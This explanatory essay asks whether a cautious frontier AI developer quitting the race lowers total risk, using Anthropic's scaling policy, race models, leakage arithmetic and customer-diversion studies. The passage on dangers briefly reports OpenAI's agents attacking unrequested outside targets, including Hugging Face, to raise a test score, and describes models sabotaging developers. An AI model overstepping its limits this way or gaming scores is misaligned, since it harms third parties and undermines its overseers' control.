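# Does a cautious developer leaving the frontier AI race reduce overall risk?

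## The question and the companies involved

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The leaders of several of these companies say the technology could cause a catastrophe. They can try to build it more carefully than their rivals would, or they can decline to build it. Stopping removes one source of danger, but if less careful firms take on the company's customers, researchers and computers, the world could end up less safe than before.

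Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued against pausing alone in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. The company wrote that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, "that could result in a world that is less safe", because the firms with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It did not quantify either effect. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps the passage almost word for word.

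The passage explains a change of policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to do the latter alone. In a post on the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that politics had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards.

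Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some circumstances. If it has a clear lead with a model that could dramatically speed up research, it will delay until it loses that lead or can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise covers the case in dispute, where rivals are close behind and careless.

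Michael Dickens (2026), in *A frontier AI company should shut down*, wants any one of these companies to close and announce, "We are too worried that we don't know how to make this technology safe." Dickens thinks the usual objection, that someone else will build it anyway, wrongly treats everyone else's behavior as fixed. Governments would find it hard to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that shut itself down for fear of killing everyone, and rivals who say they would slow down if others did would find it harder to keep saying so. Dickens does not expect a shutdown by itself to produce regulation or a general slowdown, but argues that it is better than racing ahead while doing some safety research. Dickens also thinks that the company's safety research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and that much of it could continue using existing models after a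 shutdown. A company could also spend its whole budget on safety research and coordination until the money ran out.

Anthropic has since made its case more precisely in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), where Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation they think is missing. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A Lawfare commentary agrees that one lab's pause would accomplish little, but it relies on Anthropic's reasoning and so adds little independent support. Changing the front-runner increases risk only if the new one is more dangerous, and Anthropic's argument also assumes that governments and rivals would not react to the pause. Dickens and Anthropic mainly disagree about how dangerous the new front-runner would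 be and whether governments and rivals would react.

### Who is at the frontier

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, lead the frontier AI race in December 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) calls the other two Anthropic's biggest "closed-model rivals", meaning that customers use each company's best models through a service it controls. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train very large models. Dawn's report on Anthropic's June essay mentions both alongside OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and the French firm Mistral. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba follow, mostly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

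Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to make the race sound close. Still, if his estimate is even roughly right, a company that stopped would fall behind within months, and customers who wanted the best model could switch to a competitor almost at once.

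Economists call a market with a handful of large sellers an oligopoly. Each seller is big enough that its decisions affect the others' plans, and high costs of entry keep the number of sellers small. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines the filing the company made before selling shares to the public, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. A newcomer could not easily replace a firm of that size, so most of what it left behind would probably go to existing companies. Open-weight models complicate this a little, because a customer can move to one without signing up with any of the leaders.

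Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on regardless of what the other does, even though both would prefer that both stopped. The comparison fits Anthropic's argument well but Dickens's poorly, because Dickens thinks one player's stopping could change the choices the others face.

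### Why Anthropic is the usual example

Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. The essay *Two Anthropics* divides their thesis into two parts. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded labs reach the frontier, so such labs have to stay there. The second is that competition over safety will lead rivals to improve their own, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic is a natural test case because the argument for its existence depends on what would happen without it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a company run this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it did not exist. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if its leaders came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

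Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, however, reads the same filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By Mowshowitz's account, a special class of share lets the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely, so a few people could in principle order it to leave the frontier race. But its business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not build such AI.

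Whether Anthropic deserves to be called cautious depends on the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practice "still woefully inadequate" and argues that its racing induces others to race. If that is correct, Anthropic's presence does harm that Amodei's comparison needs to include.

The question applies to Anthropic and to any other developer that claims to be more careful than its competitors. OpenAI has also made such claims. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that a security incident in July 2026 forced the company to pause its own training. The month before, OpenAI had argued that decisions about the pace of AI should not be "left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This argument supports regulation, but it also gives a single firm a reason not to act alone.

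### What counts as leaving

People in this debate use "stopping" for several quite different acts.

The most drastic way to exit is to close down. The company dissolves, its staff look for work, and somebody else takes over its computers. A milder option is to stop frontier training but keep selling existing models. The company would keep its customers for a while and have income that could pay for safety research. But with rivals only months apart, its models would soon look old. Both options count as exits here because the developer permanently stops frontier training.

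In a unilateral pause, one developer stops for a time without waiting for the others. OpenAI's July pause was one, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has now put off pretraining its next model until at least January. A pausing company keeps its staff and computers, so rivals have much less to absorb than if it left the race. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability gets built in a given jurisdiction. Amodei (2026) stresses in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing does not mean halting training.

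A company can also finish a model and withhold it. In spring 2026 Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, but gave it to selected organizations to find and fix software flaws, under a program called Project Glasswing. Withholding a model limits misuse by outsiders but does not slow the company down much, because its staff can still use the model. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but even a much lower figure would mean that the withheld model was speeding up work on its successors.

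Finally, a rival can buy the company. The cautious developer then no longer makes its own decisions, and the buyer gets its people, models and computers more or less intact. This is close to the worst case for anyone who worries about rivals absorbing a safety-minded firm. The seller could attach conditions to the sale, but would have to trust the buyer to keep them.

No frontier developer has left the race for safety reasons. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, one developer pausing while others continued without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen", and repeated this in July. The stoppages since then have been short, and the companies intended to resume. So there is no direct evidence of what an exit would do, and both sides argue from theory and analogy.

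### The dangers at issue

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms advanced AI could cause, such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its policy describes several ways this could happen. A model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological or chemical weapon, or give a well-funded team the expertise to develop a new one. A model with wide access to sensitive systems could pursue unintended aims and sabotage its developers, perhaps by tampering with how they train its successors. AI could also automate AI research, making the other dangers arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

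The incident that led to OpenAI's pause partly illustrates the worry about sabotage. During a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents, trying to get a better score, attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

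An exit would affect these dangers differently. If any company sells a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, an attacker can use that one, so removing the most careful seller may not reduce this risk. The danger from automated research depends more on how fast the leading companies are moving, so losing one of them could delay it. A single figure for "risk" hides this difference, and the two sides probably disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind.

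### Learning from exits in other industries

Firms in other industries leave their markets all the time, and economists have worked out ways to measure what follows.

When a product loses customers or is withdrawn, the *diversion ratio* to a rival is the share of those customers who switch to that rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer closes and 100 business customers have to choose again. If 50 go to one rival, 30 go to another and 20 buy from nobody in the market, the diversion ratios are 50 and 30 percent. The remaining 20 customers take the *outside option*, which means they hire people or do without. Whether a customer who downloads a free open-weight model belongs with those 20 depends on how one defines the market, and the choice can change the estimates considerably.

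Where customers go is only part of the question, because the danger comes from frontier work. The *recapture rate* is the share of the departing developer's staff, computing power and money that ends up in frontier work at rivals. It can differ from the diversion ratios, since a rival could win most of the customers but hire few of the researchers.

*Leakage* is a term from climate policy. If one country cuts its cement output by 100 tonnes and producers elsewhere raise theirs by 40, leakage is 40 percent and world output falls by 60 tonnes. If leakage exceeds 100 percent, world output rises. Pollution can rise even while output falls if the other producers are dirtier. Similarly, a cautious developer's exit could raise overall risk even if it reduces total AI development, if the developers that take up its work are less cautious.

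The effect of a company's exit is hard to measure because a failing firm has usually been losing customers for years, so its rivals would have grown even if it had survived. Researchers therefore look for a *natural experiment*, an outside event that shows cause and effect without a planned trial. A fire that shuts a healthy factory is a good example because it has nothing to do with demand, so any change in competitors' business afterwards is probably due to the closure. If a successful AI developer quit over safety, its exit would be more like the fire than like a business failure.

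A *merger retrospective* measures what happened to prices, output or research after a merger, often by comparing the market with similar ones that had no merger. Mergers are relevant here because, like a developer leaving the race, they remove an independent competitor. But the buyer usually keeps much of the acquired company's capacity, so these studies are a better guide to what would happen if the developer were sold than if it shut down.

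These studies can show what tends to raise or lower the number for AI, though they can't supply the number itself. They are relevant because some effects of a firm's exit are the same everywhere: customers need a substitute, staff need jobs, equipment has other uses, and the surviving firms have one fewer competitor. Four differences limit how far the results apply to AI.

Averages over many firms are of little use here because there are so few frontier developers. One executive's decision to speed up or hold back could outweigh any general tendency.

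Chips are scarce, and Favaro and Clark list the supply of chips and electricity among the things that may limit AI progress. If that supply does limit progress, a rival that took over the departed company's computers would gain computing power it could not otherwise have bought. Leakage could then be higher than in most industries, where a rival that wants to expand can order more machines and so gains little from a departing firm's equipment.

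A developer's knowledge would largely remain in the field if it left the race, because AI researchers take much of what they know to their next employer and rivals may have worked out the rest already. The narrow gaps between the leading companies are consistent with knowledge spreading fast, although companies that spend similar sums on similar chips might stay close together anyway.

The last difference is who suffers the harm. Merger studies mostly treat higher prices and lower output as harmful because they hurt customers. The worst harms from AI would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the company responsible, so a fall in output that counts as a loss in a merger study could be a gain here. A finding about how output changed can therefore apply to AI even where the study's conclusion about whether the change was good or bad does not.

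## How to calculate whether an exit lowers risk

Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how large each effect of an exit must be to change whether overall risk rises or falls. The result depends largely on whether every unit of frontier work adds risk, as factory output adds pollution, or whether risk comes mainly from whichever developer first reaches a dangerous capability.

### If every unit of frontier work adds risk

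Let *s* be the leaving developer's share of the world's frontier effort, meaning some mix of staff, computing power and money. Its rivals account for the remaining 1 − *s*. Set the risk from one unit of rivals' effort at 1. The *relative hazard*, *q*, is then the risk from one unit of the leaving developer's effort, so a firm that is 30 percent safer than its rivals has a *q* of 0.7. Before the exit, total risk is proportional to

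> *sq* + (1 − *s*)

The exit removes *sq*. But rivals recapture a fraction *r* of the departed firm's effort, which adds *rs* units of work at their own hazard. They may also expand or cut the work they were already doing, by a fraction *g*, because they have one fewer competitor. And each unit of their work may become more or less dangerous, by a fraction *x*, perhaps because they no longer have a careful competitor to keep up with. After the exit, total risk is proportional to

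> (1 + *x*)[(1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) + *rs*]

Suppose first that rivals don't change their behavior, so *g* and *x* are both zero. The rivals' original work, 1 − *s*, is the same before and after the exit, so it cancels out. That leaves *sq* before the exit and *rs* after it, so exit lowers risk only if *r* is below *q*. The firm's size affects how much its exit changes risk, but not whether risk rises or falls.

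As an illustration, take a firm with 30 percent of frontier effort and a relative hazard of 0.7. Neither figure is an estimate. Risk before the exit is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 = 0.91. If rivals recapture half of its effort, risk afterwards is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, a fall of about 6.6 percent. If they recapture 90 percent, risk is 0.97, a rise of the same size. Here is the change in risk for some other invented values, with *s* still at 0.3:

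| Recapture rate | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.7 | *q* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | −7.1% | −13.2% | −18.6% |
| 50% | 0 | −6.6% | −12.4% |
| 70% | +7.1% | 0 | −6.2% |
| 90% | +14.1% | +6.6% | 0 |

A firm that is only slightly safer than its rivals should therefore leave unless they would pick up nearly all of its work. A firm that is twice as safe should stay if they would pick up more than half. Evidence on recapture has to come from what happens to a departing firm's customers, staff and computers, and evidence on *q* from comparing the developers' safety records.

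These numbers understate how much rivals' reactions matter. If *x* is zero, exit lowers risk when *r* + *g*(1 − *s*)/*s* < *q*. The left-hand side is leakage, as a share of the departing firm's effort. With *s* at 0.3, a 1 percent increase in rivals' existing work has the same effect as 2.3 percentage points of recapture, because the rivals are so much bigger. In the example with 50 percent recapture, the gain disappears if rivals expand that work by 8.6 percent, or if each unit of their work becomes 7 percent more dangerous. Either change would be modest for companies growing this quickly, so someone who knew the recapture rate exactly could still be wrong about whether exit lowers risk.

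The formula gives changes in hazard, which differ somewhat from changes in the probability of catastrophe. If several developers could each cause the same catastrophe and one leaves, another will often cause it anyway. A 6.6 percent fall in hazard lowers a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to about 9.4 percent, but lowers a 75 percent chance only to about 72.6 percent.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modeled how rivals might react. Three identical labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, so each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it creates. Gan takes a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and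 defines full speed as each lab spending half its computing power on capabilities.

When one of the three labs cuts its research almost to zero, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. Most of the improvement comes from that lab's own cutback. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have been about 61 percent if the others had not slowed. The example's assumptions favor an exit, because the labs are all equally dangerous (*q* is 1) and nobody takes over the idle lab's researchers or computers (*r* is zero). If the prize is small compared with the rest of what a lab stands to lose, a modest cutback by one lab makes the others speed up.

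Gan also finds a risk of 53 percent when only two labs race. Using this figure to estimate what happens when one of three labs leaves requires an unusual assumption, that two labs working at a given speed create as much total danger as three. This amounts to full recapture, so the whole improvement comes from the two labs slowing to 11 percent, because each has fewer rivals to take the prize from. If real companies respond less strongly to having one fewer competitor, most of the benefit disappears.

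### If the danger comes from whoever is first

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's model of AI development as a race. Each competitor chooses how safe to be, safety slows development, and the winner's choice alone determines the chance of disaster. Competitors therefore have a reason to cut safety to win, which pushes the others to do the same.

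In an example with invented numbers, a cautious firm has a 30 percent chance of being first to a dangerous capability, and if it is, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. Its rivals together have a 70 percent chance of being first, and if one of them is, the risk is 15 percent. Total risk is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 15, or 13.5 percent. If the cautious firm leaves, one of the rivals is certain to be first, and the risk rises to 15 percent.

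Leaving can then reduce risk only by causing delay. If each month of delay cuts the remaining risk by 1 percent, so that 15 percent becomes 14.85 after a month, a delay of about ten and a half months is needed to bring the risk back to 13.5 percent.

That 1 percent is a guess, and the answer is very sensitive to it. In Gan's model, a month of extra delay at full speed removes about 6 percent of the total hazard, whether the starting risk is 75 percent or 25 percent. At that rate, the cautious firm's exit would need to gain less than two months. But Gan's extra months come from all the labs slowing down while their safety research continues. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having a model in use, which accumulates month by month. If safety research made no progress, delay would therefore make things worse, because people would live with the dangerous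 models for longer. So 6 percent is probably too high if the departing firm was doing a lot of the safety research and stops.

Cutting back on research also gains less time than you might expect. In Gan's model, a lab that halves the share of computing power it spends on research takes 22.1 months to get through the dangerous period instead of 18. The delay is only 4.1 months because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

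### When the two calculations disagree

With rivals' risk set at 1, both calculations give the risk before the exit as 1 − *s*(1 − *q*), where *s* is the firm's share of effort in the first calculation and its chance of finishing first in the race. After the exit, the first calculation assumes that rivals replace only part of the firm's effort. In the race, another firm always finishes, so replacement is complete, equivalent to a recapture rate of 100 percent.

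Whether we add up effort or model a race can reverse the answer for the same firm. The firm in the race example has a relative hazard of two thirds (10 percent against its rivals' 15). If it also accounts for 30 percent of frontier effort, and rivals recapture half of that share when it leaves, then adding up effort shows its exit lowering risk by 5.6 percent. In the race model, its exit raises risk by 11 percent unless it slows the race.

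The first calculation works well for accidents like the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. Every developer running such agents has its own chance of an accident, so fewer developers running fewer agents should mean fewer accidents. The race calculation works well for a takeover by the first system capable of one, provided that whoever builds the first safe system can then prevent later systems from taking over. If later systems stay dangerous, finishing first matters less and the number of developers matters more. Neither calculation works very well for biological weapons, because an attacker needs access to only the least protected model.

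The effect of an exit also depends on the departing firm's position in the race. Losing the third-place firm might cut total effort by 15 percent without delaying the first arrival at all. If the leader drops out, the first arrival is delayed until the runner-up gets there, which could be only months later if the companies are close. Anthropic assumes this kind of race when it worries about a new front-runner.

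### A more reckless front-runner

The 15 percent in the race example is an average across rivals that pose different risks. Suppose one rival has a 40 percent chance of being first and would bring a 12 percent risk, and another has a 30 percent chance and would bring a 19 percent risk. If the safer rival picks up all of the departing firm's chance of winning, risk after the exit is 14.1 percent, and a delay of a bit over four months offsets the increase. If the more dangerous rival does, risk is 16.2 percent, and the delay needed is about eighteen months.

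One argument for expecting the second outcome is that testing a model takes time, and so does retraining one that fails. A firm that skips these steps gets ahead, and its better models then attract more investment and help with the next round of research, which widens the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers who are willing to abandon safety may be the first to build superintelligence. Gan's companion paper on countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), similarly finds that a leader gets overtaken if it advances more slowly than its follower does through its own research, unless the leader finishes first. On this view, even improved safety methods can backfire if they are voluntary, because careful firms adopt them and slow down while a careless firm takes the lead.

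The assumption that caution slows a developer down a lot is the weak step in the argument. Anthropic is one of the three leading companies, so either its precautions have slowed it fairly little or it has been less cautious than assumed.

The same pressure also weakens the case for staying. To keep its 30 percent chance of winning, a cautious firm has to keep pace, which may mean taking fewer precautions. If its own risk rises from 10 to 14 percent, total risk is 14.7 percent with the firm in the race and 15 percent without it. Two months of delay would then reduce risk by about as much as the firm's presence does. The case for staying therefore depends on how careful the firm will be at the finish, when the pressure is greatest, and its past record alone isn't enough to justify it.

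### Would others do it anyway?

Both calculations estimate the difference one firm makes, given what the others do. Anthropic's scaling policy calls this a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed" by other companies' AI. The word "unavoidably" is contentious, since the other companies could avoid posing those risks by stopping.

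The policy puts some conditions on this reasoning. If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison affected its decision, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval from only two executives. These conditions require the company to explain its decision and get approval, but they don't set a level of risk at which it would stop regardless of its rivals.

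That omission matters because small additions compound. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discusses the marginal risk of openly released models, which is the risk they add compared with what is already available. It warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which each release adds a little risk and the total eventually becomes unacceptable, unless companies or regulators first set a level of risk they will tolerate. Twenty releases that each added 2 percent to the existing risk would raise the total by almost half.

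Another objection, a moral one, is that people don't usually accept "others would do it anyway" as an excuse for endangering someone. Imagine two factories that each dump enough poison into a river to kill everyone in a town downstream. Together they kill the whole town, even though neither makes any difference given what the other is doing. A method that judges each factory only by the difference it makes would wrongly find neither at fault.

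Defenders of staying can answer that the people at risk care about the total risk. If a firm's presence lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 13.5 percent, then leaving to avoid complicity makes everybody else less safe. This is a strong reply if the numbers are right. But to lower total risk by 1.5 percentage points, the firm accepts a 3 percent chance (30 percent of 10 percent) of causing the catastrophe itself. Someone who cares only about outcomes will accept that, but someone who thinks causing a disaster is much worse than failing to prevent one may refuse, and better estimates would not settle their disagreement.

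Better estimates would help with the factual part of the excuse that "others would do it anyway," which is the claim that rivals would replace all of a firm's work if it left. If they would replace only half, the other half exists because the firm chose to do it, and the firm is responsible for that half even by its own standard of counting only the difference it makes.

### If every firm reasons this way

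If every firm makes the same calculation and concludes that it should stay, nobody stops. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that each company can slow itself but not the others, so a company pausing alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* applies this to governments. It warns of "global Russian roulette" if officials in several powers accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems worse.

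Under the effort calculation, some firms would lower risk by leaving. The most dangerous firm has a relative hazard above 1, so its exit lowers risk even if rivals recapture all of its effort, as long as they don't otherwise change what they do. Once it has left, the same is true of the next most dangerous firm. If firms judged their relative hazard honestly and accurately, cared only about total risk, and had rivals that never recaptured all of their effort, they would leave one after another until only the safest remained.

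In practice, firms may be mistaken about which is safest, or may care more about winning than about reducing risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap" in a race between two players with different beliefs about the risk of misaligned AI. If two firms each believe that the other is 40 percent more dangerous, both can see staying in the race as the responsible choice, even though at least one of them is wrong about the other. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake has a strong motive to believe that it is the safe one. This objection seems better than the general complaint about marginal reasoning because it identifies the input most likely to be biased, which is a firm's estimate of its own safety relative to its rivals.

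The usual reply is that firms should stop together. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, went further in comments reported by Axios, saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." In its June essay, as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic promised research on ways to verify that developers around the world had stopped. A binding rule would do more than one firm's restraint, but restraint by one firm may still help. In Gan's model, a lab that holds back alone achieves 27 percent of the reduction in risk that would follow if all three labs had to hold back, whereas *Who Can Say No?* predicts no reduction from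 one lab's restraint.

Game theory also gives some reason to think that some developers might stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each race, slow down or pause, and that both lose everything in a disaster. Only racing is stable when the hazard is low, only mutual restraint is stable when it is high enough, and either can last at intermediate levels. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will give way first. For an exit, *g* could therefore be large and negative if rivals already believe the danger is severe, and close to zero or positive if they don't.

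Marginal reasoning can also spread from one company's policy to another's. OpenAI's safety framework has a clause, quoted in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), for cases where another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes Anthropic's honesty about what it can't promise alone, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic's decision to stay on these terms causes part of the rivals' hazard, and an exit that removed the excuse would make *x* negative. In the example with 90 percent recapture, a 6 percent fall in rivals' hazard would nearly cancel the harm from leaving.

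## Where the customers go

When a developer leaves the frontier race, its customers decide which rivals gain revenue and how much. In other industries, when storms, votes or experiments have suddenly removed popular products, the largest rival often hasn't gained the most, and some customers have stopped buying altogether.

### Market shares and close substitutes

The simplest forecast assumes that stranded customers spread themselves over the remaining options in proportion to how popular each one already is. If firm A closes, the predicted diversion ratio to firm B is

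> B's share of the market ÷ (1 − A's share)

Once A has closed, anyone with market data can calculate the actual figure:

> (B's share afterwards − B's share before) ÷ A's share before

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developer A serves 30 percent of potential business customers, developer B serves 40 percent, developer C serves 20 percent, and the other 10 percent use no AI model. After A closes, B serves 50 percent, C serves 38 percent, and 12 percent use no model.

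| | Share before | Predicted diversion from A | Share afterwards | Actual diversion from A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 40% | 57% | 50% | 33% |
| C | 20% | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| No AI model | 10% | 14% | 12% | 7% |

The formula predicts that B will win twice as many of A's customers as C will, because B is twice as big. Instead, C wins nearly twice as many as B, presumably because its product is more like A's. If C is also the more careless developer, a forecast based on market shares will underestimate the danger of A's exit.

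In *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021) checked forecasts of this kind against what happened when an earthquake, two tornadoes and Superstorm Sandy closed six American hospitals between 1994 and 2013. They fitted eight standard models to patient records from before each disaster. The crudest used market shares alone, while others accounted for travel time, hospital quality, and patients' age and illness. They then compared the models' forecasts with 94 actual diversion ratios from the closures.

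Every model underestimated the large diversions. When a hospital took in 20 percent of the displaced patients, one of the more detailed models predicted about 15 percent on average. For each further 10 percentage points of actual diversion, the better models fell short by roughly another 4 points, and the model that used only market shares by roughly another 6. That detailed model also overestimated, by more than 7 points, the combined share of patients going to the small hospitals that the researchers had grouped together.

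One likely explanation is that the displaced patients disliked traveling more than their neighbors did. They had picked the hospital because it was close, so they went to the next closest. When the researchers allowed for such differences, the bias shrank by 20 to 25 percent. Similarly, a business that chose Claude because it writes good software would probably look for the next best model at that, whatever its developer's overall market share.

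Some patients may also have followed their doctors. After Sandy closed NYU Langone, a large teaching hospital in Manhattan, the detailed model predicted that 7 percent of its patients would go to Lenox Hill Hospital, but 20 percent did. Lenox Hill had reportedly welcomed NYU's doctors, and NYU's regular doctors made 45 percent of their admissions there in the following weeks. The researchers found no similar pattern for the other two New York hospitals that closed. Still, a rival that hires a departing developer's staff might also win some of its customers, so estimates of where staff and customers go should not treat them as independent.

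The same bias appears outside hospitals. In *Effects of Product Availability*, Conlon and Mortimer (2010) ran eight experiments in which they removed best-selling snacks from 60 vending machines in Chicago office buildings. Their demand models also underpredicted sales of the closest substitutes and overpredicted sales of everything else.

### How many customers leave the market

The hospital study provides little evidence about people who go without care, because it counts only patients admitted to a hospital. In its data, monthly admissions in the affected areas fell 6 to 14 percent after the disasters. But damaged homes and the time of year could account for much of that drop, and few people with a serious illness can choose to skip hospital.

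Snacks are easier to skip. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2019) analyzed four of the removals in more detail, using 66 vending machines. Each removal lasted two and a half to three weeks, and a card in the empty slot marked the product as temporarily unavailable.

Even with an experiment, the share who bought nothing was hard to measure. Total snack sales often varied by more than 20 percent from one week to the next, and the removals happened to fall in busy periods. Average weekly sales were higher with Snickers missing than in ordinary weeks, which nobody would attribute to the lack of Snickers. The researchers therefore compared each machine only with its own sales in weeks when total demand was plausibly similar. The raw results were still impossible, because the gains of all the products that gained added up to more than the lost sales. Requiring every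 diversion ratio to be at least zero, and all of them to add up to 100 percent, changed the results a lot:

| Product removed | Product that gained most (adjusted diversion) | Bought nothing, raw | Bought nothing, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snickers | Peanut M&Ms (18%) | 48% | 23% |
| Peanut M&Ms | Snickers (16%) | 49% | 36% |
| Zoo Animal Crackers | Rold Gold pretzels (10%) | 50% | 22% |
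| Famous Amos cookies | Sun Chips (16%) | 48% | 21% |

On the adjusted figures, between 64 and 79 percent of buyers took another snack, though not always from another company. Mars makes Snickers, both kinds of M&Ms and Twix. At least 38 percent of Snickers buyers switched to another Mars product, and fewer than 40 percent went to a competing manufacturer. Anthropic was in a similar position when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, because customers could keep using its other models. If Anthropic closed, they would all have to go elsewhere, so the results for a single product understate how many customers rivals would gain.

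Market shares can be especially misleading about how many customers would switch to buying nothing. Using data on car sales, the same paper compared the market-share formula with a fuller model of what buyers want. If a car disappeared, the formula typically predicted that about 89 percent of its buyers would buy no new car, while the fuller model put this at 13 percent. The formula's figure is so high because most households don't buy a new car in any given year, but people who were about to buy one are unlike most households. Similarly, the fact that plenty of companies pay for no frontier model is weak evidence about what a company that already relies on one would do if it lost access.

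Customers' reactions to price rises would mislead in the same direction. A small price rise drives away only the customers closest to leaving, whereas removing a product displaces loyal customers too. In the published version of the paper, Conlon and Mortimer (2021) estimated from the car data that the share of displaced buyers who bought no car was about 30 percent lower after a removal than after a small price rise.

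A much larger share of customers switched to something other than a rival when Uber and Lyft both stopped service in Austin, Texas, in May 2016, after the city's voters upheld a rule on background checks for drivers. For *Measuring the Impact of an Unanticipated Suspension of Ride-Sourcing in Austin, Texas*, Hampshire, Simek and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,840 former users. Of these, 42 percent had moved to another ride service, 41 percent to a personal vehicle and 3 percent to public transit. About 9 percent had bought an additional vehicle because of the suspension.

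The survey also shows why counting customers can exaggerate how much business rivals gain. The University of Michigan's *Evidence that Uber, Lyft reduce car ownership* (2017) reports that respondents made the kind of trip they had last taken with Uber or Lyft 5.65 times a month before the departure and 2.01 times afterwards, a fall of 64 percent. If the people who moved to another ride service cut back as much as everyone else, rivals picked up only about 15 percent of the original trips. That is a rough figure based on people's memories, and the lead researcher warned that the results might not hold for the whole city.

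New companies quickly replaced part of the service Austin lost when Uber and Lyft left. The university counted 12 app-based services that entered the market, though many did not last. The most popular was RideAustin, a nonprofit that started with $7 million from local technology investors, according to Axios' *What Minneapolis can learn from Uber and Lyft's year-long exit in Austin* (2024). Seven million dollars would not pay for a frontier model, so AI newcomers could do little more than sell access to open-weight models.

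The Austin case also differs from the exit of one cautious developer because both leading companies left at once. If only Uber had left, most of its riders could have switched to Lyft immediately. The 42 percent is therefore probably well below the share rivals would gain if one developer left and two comparable ones stayed.

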